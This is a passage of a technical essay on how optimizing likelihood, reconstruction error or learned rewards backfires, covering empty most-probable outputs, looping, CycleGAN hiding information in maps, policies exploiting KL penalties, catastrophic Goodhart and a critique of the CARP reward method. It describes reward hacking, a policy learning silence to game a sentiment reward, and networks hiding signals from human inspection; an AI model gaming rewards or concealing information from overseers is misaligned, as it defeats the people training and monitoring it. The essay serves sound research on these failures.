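| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 | 5.90 |
| Faces, 256 by 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 | 5.02 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 | 1.92 |

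Negative values are possible because a density can exceed one. The differences are 7 to 12 times the standard deviation among ordinary samples, which is why ordinary sampling doesn't produce such images. The differences also far exceed the 0.72 bits per dimension possible under a fitted Gaussian.

The high-density images were blank when the search started from heavy noise, cartoon-like when it started from moderate noise, and blurry when it started from light noise. The training sets contained no cartoons. In a separate test, Karczewski and colleagues blurred photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was 97% in magnitude. Those images included seven levels of blur, from none to extreme, so the correlation among ordinary photographs could be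 weaker.

A typicality test would flag these images because their likelihoods are far above average, but a search can also target the average likelihood. In the 2018 experiment with Glow, plain grey images scored 0.589 bits per dimension, random noise 15.8 and new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46. If the parts of an image contributed independently to the score, an image with noise in 19% of its area and grey everywhere else would score about 3.46 and pass the test, despite looking nothing like a photograph. The parts aren't independent in a real flow, so the exact proportion would differ, but a search could adjust it until the score matched.

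### The most probable text

The same problem appeared early in machine translation. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which builds several candidate translations from left to right and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents an exact search. Every added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the search can abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far.

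The most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these errors kept its output usable. The problem was worst for long inputs, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences above 40 tokens.

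Stahlberg and Byrne then required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence. Many of the most probable ones were still only 30% to 50% as long. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length corrected the bias toward short translations, but exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search, at 36.4 against 37.0 on a subset of the sentences.

In open-ended writing, repetition is the more familiar failure. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Large. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is lower for more probable text. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, and text from beam search had a perplexity of 1.48. Over 200 tokens, this gives the generated text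 a log-likelihood about 425 nats higher.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, ended in a repeated phrase in 73.66% of passages, compared with 0.28% for human text. Each repetition made the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that larger models wouldn't solve this, because people avoid stating the obvious and so never write the most predictable text.

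Even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, consider a scientific paper for which 2¹⁰⁰ different abstracts would be equally good. Suppose a share ε of the training examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty text. Under the true distribution, each good abstract has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output has probability ε/10. Each bad output is therefore more probable than any good abstract whenever ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰.

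If one example in a trillion is bad, a model that has learned the distribution perfectly will produce a bad output once in a trillion samples. No realistic test by random sampling would find it, but a search for the most probable text would return a bad output every time, because the good abstracts' probability, though nearly all of the total, is divided among so many texts that each has almost none. If a short sentence had only 20 good translations, a bad output would be the most probable only if ε exceeded one third.

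Yoshida and colleagues also used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts in three language models with seven billion parameters. That response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA, a general-purpose model, and for 16% and 7.7% with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. LLaMA's non-empty responses mostly answered factual questions with a single correct answer, which fits the argument about the number of good outputs. In translation, the probability of an empty output fell as the source grew longer, but more slowly than the probability of each good translation.

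Ruling out the known failure can help. When the search considered only outputs of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations and story endings were nearly always fluent, as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. But the LLaMA models had other degenerate modes that a length constraint wouldn't remove, such as copies of the prompt. High probability can also be a sign of quality. Suppose writers misspell one word in ten, in many different ways. Only about one 100-word story in 38,000 would then be free of errors, but the most probable story would have none.

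Current models still loop when decoding favours probable tokens, though the rate varies widely between models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models that write out long chains of reasoning on problems from a school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Low temperature settings concentrate sampling on the most probable tokens. At these settings, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37%. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30%, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in only 4%.

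Pipis and colleagues trace part of the looping problem to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose that the training data contain the correct next step with probability 0.7 and a restatement of an earlier fact with probability 0.3. If a model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, maximum-likelihood training gives each of the five a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Restating the fact is then the most probable choice, and after the restatement the same choice comes up again. Consistent with this, one of the small models looped on 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones. They found little looping in several ordinary instruction-tuned models.

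More recent results for long-form writing are also encouraging. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, had nine models write texts of at least 2,000 words and let each model end its text on its own. At the standard temperature of 1, 90–93% of the texts were coherent throughout and didn't end in a loop. One of the sampling rules they used usually leaves only one candidate token, so it is close to greedy decoding at most steps. When they forced models to continue to 16,000 tokens, quality ratings fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5.

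These newer experiments use decoding that picks one token at a time and doesn't search for the most probable complete text. So they can't rule out that a current model's most probable answer to an open-ended question is empty.

### Low reconstruction error through hidden information

Optimization can also lower a reconstruction error in a way that defeats its purpose. CycleGAN is a system that converts images of one kind into another without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns the map back into a photograph. Training minimizes the reconstruction error

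|G(F(x)) − x|

together with the corresponding error for maps. Two further networks, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, push the outputs of F and G to look realistic. The reconstruction term is supposed to ensure that the map represents the same place as the photograph.

The reconstructions were nearly perfect, even for photographs outside the training set, but they contained details that the maps didn't visibly show. For example, G correctly restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof from an area of the map that looked solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's local contrast, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty.

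To test whether this pattern carried the information, they added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 changed the reconstructions almost as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstructions. Smoother noise had little effect on them, although it changed the map's visible content more than it changed the hidden pattern.

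Many photographs with different roof colours and trees correspond to the same faithful map, so a pair of networks that exchanged only visible map content would always have some reconstruction error. Hiding the missing details in the map removes most of that error while keeping the map realistic enough to satisfy the other part of the objective.

Chu and colleagues compare this with an adversarial attack, a small change to a network's input that produces an output of the attacker's choice. They started from an arbitrary map and adjusted its pixels until G produced a chosen aerial photograph. The altered map looked the same as the original. As CycleGAN's training continued, smaller alterations were enough, so G was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals. Training adjusts both F and G to lower the same reconstruction error, which falls when F encodes hidden information that G can decode.

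In this failure, unlike when an autoencoder happens to reconstruct an anomaly, the reconstruction error directly shaped the intermediate image. The networks learned to lower the error with a code that a person looking at the map wouldn't notice. Adding noise to the map during training would block this particular code, but the networks might learn a more robust one instead of using visible content. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, so that lowering the error depends less on hiding that information in the picture.

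### A KL penalty towards a learned imitator

Unlike a reward for high likelihood, a KL penalty discourages the policy from concentrating its probability on a few outputs, because it is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y). On its own, it is lowest when the policy matches the reference model, so it doesn't lead the policy towards empty or repetitive text. But if the reward for such an output y is high, the penalty for always producing it is only −log π_ref(y), or 9.2 nats for an empty reply with a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model.

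The reference model is usually a learned imitator of people whose behaviour the developer trusts, and it may allow things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. A policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

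Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts by Solomonoff induction. It assigns a weight to every computable way of predicting behaviour, starting with more weight on those with shorter programs, and updates the weights on the observed data. By the theorem, after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence. The bound depends mainly on the lengths of the programs needed to describe the event and the reward, not on how cautious the trusted people are.

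The proof constructs a modified copy of each predictor in the imitator's collection. The copy makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event occurs, then switches to a reward-seeking policy. If the instructions for the switch add Δ bits to the program, the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The training data can't reduce this ratio, because the original and the copy have made identical predictions so far. For Δ = 20, the switch gets about one millionth of the imitator's weight. The total penalty for a policy that makes the switch is therefore at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, over its remaining lifetime.

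More training data helps only by making the simplest remaining unprecedented event more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The weakness is that a cautious learner can't rule out simple actions in situations it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance, since any policy with a finite divergence from the reference model gives zero probability to actions that are impossible under that model.

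They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. A policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model measured how positive each student reply was, and the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that measurement. Mixtral was also the reference model, and they built the policy so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

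With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to produce empty teacher lines. These led to empty student replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The policy used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines, so continuing used very little of the budget. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and hence more rewards. With 10 nats, it could only partly establish the pattern.

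In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified model's teacher better than the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the share of empty lines stayed about the same for 10 nats and rose for 20 nats, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the divergence per token is small, and Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total.

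They also argue that a constraint based on the real conversations behind Mixtral's training data would have discouraged this policy more strongly. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations. This guess is plausible, but they didn't measure the share.

The experiment supports the claim that a policy can amplify a simple behaviour while staying close to the reference model, provided that model gives the behaviour some probability. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian learner and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns this reward. Applying the theorem to the more alarming case of an agent that takes control of its own reward also requires that the agent can find a strategy for doing so and that the strategy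 has a short description.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any predictor in a plausible set assigns to it. If three predictors give an action probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the reference probability is 0, and no policy with a finite divergence from the reference can take that action. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the set contains the true model of the trusted people, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on those people directly. However, nobody has a practical way to compute this reference model for a large system.

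### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A KL penalty can also fail when the reference model is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the error. They show that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

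If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof selects all responses with a reward above some high value t and raises their combined probability to c/t. These responses add at least about c to the average reward. For large t, the cost is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

where P(U > t) is their probability under the reference model. The table shows the cost of a gain of at least about 10 for a heavy tail, P(U > t) = t⁻³, and for an exponential one, P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ:

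| Reward threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, the penalty for departing from the reference model approaches zero as the policy's extreme responses become more extreme but rarer. Almost all other responses stay the same. If the true value V is light-tailed, its average therefore can't rise noticeably above the reference model's, even though the learned reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

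They prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value of the best policy grow without limit. This can fail if the error is not independent. Suppose that the true value V follows a standard Gaussian and that the error is zero except when V is between −1 and 1, where it is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every value of V, but the highest learned rewards come mostly from large errors on mediocre responses. As selection for the learned reward U becomes stricter, the average true value therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

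The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or keep it near a target by adjusting the penalty. A bounded reward rules out this mechanism, but not the one Cohen and colleagues describe. In the teacher experiment, the policy still learned to be silent even though no reply could earn more than 1.

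To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most results looked light-tailed, but the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. Because random sampling gives little information about extreme values, they also searched for token sequences that receive a high reward from the larger model.

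The best sequence found in the search had a reward of 2.24, while the chat model's texts averaged 0.33. However, its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so the KL penalty would have been very effective against this sequence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so one with a higher reward and a smaller KL penalty could still exist.

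The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed, yet other researchers have seen true reward decline under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, with larger errors tending to occur on worse responses. If so, the positive result for light tails doesn't apply, and a light-tailed reward distribution doesn't guarantee that the KL penalty will work.

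## Training a reward model with prompt-reconstruction error

A reader who sees only an answer can often guess the question, but this is harder if the answer drifts off topic. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) uses this to choose between answers, ranking them by how well a language model predicts the question from each one. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general instructions, the selected answers had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.4% against GPT-4's answers. The win rate was 27.1% when the answers were ranked by the likelihood that the model that wrote them assigned to each one.

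Lu and colleagues apply the same idea to training the reward model. Their method, CARP, published in April 2026, measures how well an answer's features predict the prompt. The prediction error then changes what the reward model learns from human comparisons.

### Predicting the prompt from the answer

CARP starts by running the answer through Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, and taking a vector y of activations from its 14th layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents such activations by a few active features out of many, turns y into a code u. It computes one value for every feature, keeps the 192 largest and sets the rest to zero. A linear decoder then predicts the embedding x of the prompt, and the squared error of this prediction is the Semantic Alignment Score:

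s = |x − (Lu + b)|²

L and b are the decoder's weights and biases. Despite the name, a lower score means the answer is more closely aligned with the prompt.

The number of features matters for the theory below. Lu and colleagues use EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, where "32x" is the ratio of features to input values. The configuration file of its sister model, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, lists an expansion factor of 32 and an input width of 4,096, which gives 131,072 features. The weight file that EleutherAI provides is 2.15 GB, which is also the size of two matrices of 131,072 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes per number.

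CARP's decoder tries to rebuild the prompt from the answer, rather than its own input as an autoencoder does, so copying the answer perfectly would not help. The score depends on how well the answer reveals the prompt, so a strange answer can have a low score, and an ordinary answer that would fit many prompts can have a high one. An empty reply should have a high score because it contains no information about the prompt, although exact search often returned empty outputs as the most probable ones under a language model.

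Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, in different styles. The target is the same for all four, so any weight on a feature that varies only with style adds to the error. They froze the decoder and tested it on 300 preference pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A language model rewrote each chosen answer to be longer or more sycophantic without changing its content. The original had the lower score in 87.7% of cases. With one style of answer per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, or 83.3% with a larger training set of 80,000 examples. Varying the answers helped more than adding data, though the decoder may have benefited from training on rewrites similar to those in the test.

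The score does not predict which answer people prefer. The chosen answer had a lower score than the rejected one in 48.7% of 300 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance given a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. Lu and colleagues consider this desirable because the score adds information that the human labels lack. A decoder that used Llama's activations directly, without the SAE, matched the human choice 60.0% of the time but ranked the original above the rewrite in only 74.7% of cases. On general helpfulness prompts, it ranked the original higher in only 51.0% of cases, so the sparse features account for nearly all of the decoder's ability to detect stylistic rewrites there.

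### How the score changes the reward

Adding λ·s to the reward model's loss would have no effect in this case. The decoder is frozen, so s does not depend on the reward model's parameters, and its gradient with respect to them is zero. Lu and colleagues instead put the score inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

−log σ[(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ(s_chosen − s_rejected)]

If the two rewards are equal, the ordinary loss pushes them apart with a gradient of size 0.5. The gradient grows to 0.73 if the chosen answer has the better score and λ(s_chosen − s_rejected) = −1, and shrinks to 0.27 if it has the worse score and the term equals +1. The reward model therefore learns more from comparisons in which the person chose the answer that better predicts the prompt.

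To find where this training leads, regroup the terms inside σ:

(r_chosen + λ·s_chosen) − (r_rejected + λ·s_rejected)

This is the ordinary loss with r + λs in place of r. Whatever reward r_old minimizes the ordinary loss, the new loss is therefore lowest when r_new + λs = r_old, so

r_new = r_old − λs

Suppose a padded answer has an ordinary reward of 3 and a concise one has a reward of 2. If λs is 4 for the padded answer and 2.5 for the concise one, subtracting it gives new rewards of −1 and −0.5, so the concise answer now ranks higher. This can happen even for a training pair in which a person chose the padded answer.

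The formula is exact, up to a constant for each prompt, if the reward model can represent r_old − λs and training reaches the optimum. Lu and colleagues trained for two passes through about 70,000 pairs, which may leave the model well short of the optimum.

λ is 32,000 for a reward model with 2 billion parameters and 64,000 for one with 9 billion. The weights are so large because chosen and rejected answers have very similar scores. At λ = 64,000, a score difference of 0.0001 changes the term inside σ by 6.4. With equal rewards, the gradient is then 0.998 if the person chose the answer with the better score and 0.002 if they chose the other. For differences this large or larger, the loss acts almost like a filter that discards comparisons in which the person chose the answer with the worse score.

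If score differences this large were typical and training reached the optimum, the score would outweigh the ordinary reward on many pairs. Because the score matches human choices only about half the time, the reward model's accuracy would fall towards 50%. Accuracy rose instead, so either most score differences are much smaller or the trained model reproduces only part of the adjustment.

### A policy optimizes an imitation of the score

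After training, CARP no longer uses the SAE or the decoder. A single network reads the prompt and the answer and outputs a reward, which can be written as

r̂ = r_old − λs + e

where e is the error the network makes in learning the adjusted reward. A policy trained on r̂ never encounters s itself. It can earn an undeserved reward in two ways: by finding bad answers with a low s, or by finding answers with a high s for which the network failed to learn the penalty. An off-topic answer unlike anything in the 70,000 pairs could exploit the network in the second way, even though the original decoder would have flagged it.

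Imitation could also protect against some exploits. An answer might achieve a low s through an accidental combination of features, much as a carefully altered map made CycleGAN produce an arbitrary photograph. The reward model learned about the score only from its effect on ordinary pairs, so it might not have learned to reward that combination. Whether imitation helps or hurts overall depends on which kind of error a policy finds more easily.

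A developer could avoid the imitation error by training an ordinary reward model and subtracting λs from its score for each answer. At the optimum, both approaches give the same reward. Subtracting λs directly requires running Llama and the SAE on every answer, and it allows the policy to optimize against the decoder. Training one policy on each version would show how much the imitation matters.

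The unused decoder could also serve as a monitor. If a policy's learned reward rises while its answers become worse at predicting their prompts, the policy may be exploiting e. This check would stay independent only if the developer didn't use it to select answers or continue training. It would also miss any bad answer with a low s.

### Results on reward benchmarks and best-of-8

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher reward. Lu and colleagues compared CARP with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, a method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, which adds artificial comparisons, including ties, to the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent:

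| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| 2 billion, RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| 2 billion, CARP | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |
| 9 billion parameters, ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| 9 billion, RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
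| 9 billion, CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

CARP improved the weighted average at both model sizes, but RRM did better with the smaller model. Nearly half of the benchmark's pairs are reasoning problems, and they account for about 3.4 of the 3.6 points that CARP gained with the larger model. This is surprising because the score predicted human preferences between mathematics answers no better than chance. The ordinary reward model may have favoured long but wrong solutions, and subtracting λs may have removed some of this bias. Alternatively, weakening or discarding half of the comparisons may itself have a regularizing effect. Training a reward model with scores shuffled between pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

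The comparison with RRM also favours CARP somewhat, because Lu and colleagues chose λ by its results on RewardBench but ran RRM with its recommended settings after adapting it to a different kind of reward model. For the larger model, the weighted average rose from 83.04% at λ = 4,000 to 85.63% at 16,000, 86.20% at 32,000 and 86.83% at 64,000, the highest value they tried. By then, accuracy on ordinary chat had begun to fall.

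Tests with rewritten answers give more direct evidence about style. A language model lengthened each chosen answer without changing its content and then shortened the result. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the shorter version higher only 24.6% of the time. With CARP, the figure was 48.0%, close to an even split. A general penalty on rewritten text can't explain this change, because a model had rewritten both versions. Another test compared two long versions, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. The ordinary model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for CARP. With the smaller model, the figure rose from 39.8% to 56.4%. CARP made both reward models more sensitive to topic, but they still scored the drifting answer higher in more than a third of cases.

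Lu and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the score and answer length (a coefficient of about 0.01). This is weak evidence against length bias, because the answers in that sample respond to different prompts. Some prompts are much harder to predict than others, and these differences could hide a consistent effect of length among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers a reward model has to compare. The rewriting tests are therefore more informative, and they suggest that padding does raise the score.

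To test the reward models under some optimization, Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. CARP raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 from 48.31% to 49.94%. The raw win rate was 40.99% with either reward model, and the average answer shrank from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. With 805 prompts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison less noisy, but a gain of 1.6 points is still weak evidence of better answers.

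The strongest optimization in the experiments is best-of-8, which can move at most about 1.2 nats from the original model. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a policy trained on CARP's reward. The experiments therefore support the claim that CARP reduces certain biases on ordinary answers, but they don't test whether it prevents reward hacking by a trained policy.

### What the theory assumes about style

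Lu and colleagues offer two theorems as evidence that the decoder suppresses style. They write the representation of an answer as

y = f(w) + g(z)

where w is the content that depends on the prompt and z is everything else, such as tone and padding. They assume that z is independent of w and that its contribution g(z) averages zero. A constant average would also be acceptable, because the decoder's bias b can absorb it. They further assume that the contribution of style to any feature is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that large values are at least as rare as under a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

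Under these assumptions, a decoder trained on many answers learns to predict the prompt from f(w), while the contributions of style cancel out. The main complication is that the SAE keeps only the 192 largest feature values. Style can push one feature out of this group and another into it, which Lu and colleagues call a flip. They assume a margin δ, so that without style, every active feature exceeds every inactive one by at least δ. If style changes no feature by δ/2 or more, no flip can occur. For a single feature, the probability of a change that large is at most 2·exp(−δ²/8σ²). Adding this up over all m features gives

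P(flip) ≤ 2m·exp(−δ²/8σ²)

Lu and colleagues use the letter k for two unrelated quantities, m and the loss weight λ. Here m is the total number of features (131,072) rather than the number of active ones (192), because any inactive feature could become active.

A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1, which requires

δ > σ·√(8·log 2m) = σ·√(8 × 12.48) ≈ 10σ

The bound is 88 at δ = 8σ, 0.98 at 10σ, and 0.004 at 12σ. The theorem therefore requires the gap between active and inactive features to be about ten times the typical effect of style for every prompt.

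Such a gap is unlikely with so many features. If the 131,072 feature values were independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the average gap between the 192nd and 193rd largest would be about 0.0016 standard deviations. Style could then change a typical feature by only 0.00016 standard deviations before the bound became useless. Real feature values are neither Gaussian nor independent, and their gaps may be larger, but the calculation shows how strong the assumption is. The decoder may still work when the bound is uninformative. If style swaps one barely active feature for another, the other 191 stay in place and the prediction may hardly change.

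The proof also assumes that the decoder is an ordinary least-squares solution, which requires inverting an m-by-m matrix estimated from the training answers. With four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, the matrix has rank at most 80,000, but it would need rank 131,072 to be invertible. The theorem's formula therefore can't describe the decoder that Lu and colleagues trained, unless they restricted the features or added a regularizer.

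The second theorem bounds the effect of style on the prediction for a new answer. Even with unlimited data and no flips, the bound contains a term proportional to σ√m, or about 362σ. When no flips occur, style can affect the prediction only through the 192 active features. A tighter argument could therefore replace √m with √192, or about 14, but the bound would still not reach zero.

The independence assumption is doubtful even for ordinary answers. Code blocks usually accompany programming questions, and apologies often accompany requests that a model should refuse. A decoder can use these features to predict the prompt, so formatting alone could lower an answer's reconstruction error.

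Under optimization, the assumption fails for a more basic reason. A policy rewarded for a certain style will use it whenever doing so raises its reward, so the style depends on the prompt and no longer averages out. Suppose that style adds independent random noise of standard deviation 1 to each of the 4,096 values in y. The noise has a length of about √4,096 = 64, but its component in any one fixed direction is typically about 1. An optimizer that could choose any vector of length 64 could point it entirely in the direction that most improves the score. No text can produce every possible vector, so the optimizer's advantage over random noise is at most a factor of about 64. The theorems don't apply to style chosen this way, because they cover only style drawn at random from the distribution the decoder trained on.

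### Bad answers with a low score

Reconstruction error fails most clearly on answers that are on topic but false. If the question is whether tacos are Mexican, an answer that calls them a Japanese dish contains nearly as much information about the question as a correct one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the score may favour such answers and leave factual accuracy to the human comparisons. Their results on the mathematics pairs show the problem. The rejected answers there typically contain mistakes, yet the chosen answer had the lower score only 47% of the time.

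In one example, about tacos, the chosen answer mistakenly states that some places call tacos burritos, an error nobody intended as a test. A rewrite kept the error and added enthusiastic padding, which raised the decoder's score slightly, from 0.7713 to 0.7767. The score can't show whether the statement about burritos is true.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman et al., 2026) describes FLIP, a related method with the same weakness. A small language model reads only the answer and guesses the instruction, and the reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. The paper reports tests of 13 small models on sets of four answers, where random choice would be right 25% of the time. FLIP found the best answer 59.6% of the time when the task was to identify answers that addressed the request, but only 27.9% of the time when the task was about factual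 accuracy. Most false statements evidently don't change the guess, although an answer naming the panda as the animal that symbolizes the United States could lead the model to infer a question about China.

Another likely blind spot is an answer that restates the question. A copy of the prompt contains all the information needed to reconstruct it. If the copy activates the same features as a good answer on the topic, the decoder should predict the prompt well and the score should be low. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues didn't report scores for restated prompts. They trained the decoder on answers, so a copied question might activate features that the decoder handles badly.

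Wang and colleagues compared FLIP with a baseline that ranked answers by their direct word overlap with the instruction, without reconstructing it. On one set of general questions, the quality of the answer the baseline selected fell from 29.99 with one candidate to 24.71 with sixteen, so even weak selection was enough to exploit word overlap. With FLIP, quality rose to 31.51. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with FLIP as the reward and no KL penalty. The share of responses that contained the full prompt word for word fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that paraphrased it barely changed, from 34.3% to 35.3%.

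This is the best available evidence against the worry about restatement, because it comes from a policy trained on a prompt-reconstruction reward. It may not carry over to CARP. FLIP's language model can treat a repeated question as one part of the answer and infer the instruction from the rest, but CARP's decoder only adds up the contributions of features, so it has no comparable way to discount a copied question. However, CARP's reward model also learns from human choices, and people rarely prefer an answer that only repeats the question. A policy would therefore be more likely to add a restatement to an otherwise acceptable answer than to replace the answer with it.

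Reconstruction error can also miss changes in features that have little effect on the decoder's output, and this failure is harder to notice. A change Δu in the features changes the predicted embedding by L·Δu, so the score stays almost the same if the weights for the changed features are near zero. Training is meant to produce such weights, because this is how the decoder suppresses style. But a feature that doesn't help predict the prompt can still matter for the quality of the answer. For example, a feature that separates confident claims from cautious ones may not help predict the question, but false confidence can be dangerous in medical advice.

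Counting dimensions doesn't prove that some pair of real answers has the same prediction. L turns 131,072 numbers into, say, 4,096, so u can change in at least 126,976 independent directions without affecting the prediction. However, an actual code has only 192 active features, so two codes together involve at most 384. As long as the weights for any 384 features are linearly independent, two different codes always produce different predictions.

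The SAE creates directions in which small changes to y don't affect the score at all. The values of the 192 active features depend on 192 weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in y, so y can change in at least 3,904 independent directions without altering any of those sums. If the change is also too small to bring another feature into the active group, the code and the score stay the same. Larger changes may alter which features are active, and it is unknown whether any of these directions corresponds to a meaningful difference between answers.

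Two answers can also receive the same score because they lead to errors of the same size in different directions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's theorem relies on this kind of tie.

Which features the decoder ignores may depend on the particular SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward networks, only 30% of the features were shared. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest values, as CARP's does, were less consistent than an older type. The features are therefore one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a fixed list of the topics and intentions that the model represents. Scores from several SAEs might share fewer blind spots, but they would all still measure how well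 an answer predicts the prompt, so on-topic falsehoods would still go undetected.

### Good answers with a high score

The score also penalizes some correct answers. A short refusal such as "I can't help with that" fits thousands of different prompts, so the prediction that minimizes the squared error is the average of their embeddings, which is far from most of them. A detailed answer to a request for a dangerous recipe reveals what the user asked for. Subtracting λs therefore lowers the reward for refusing relative to complying. A correct one-word answer has the same disadvantage, since "yes" could answer many different questions.

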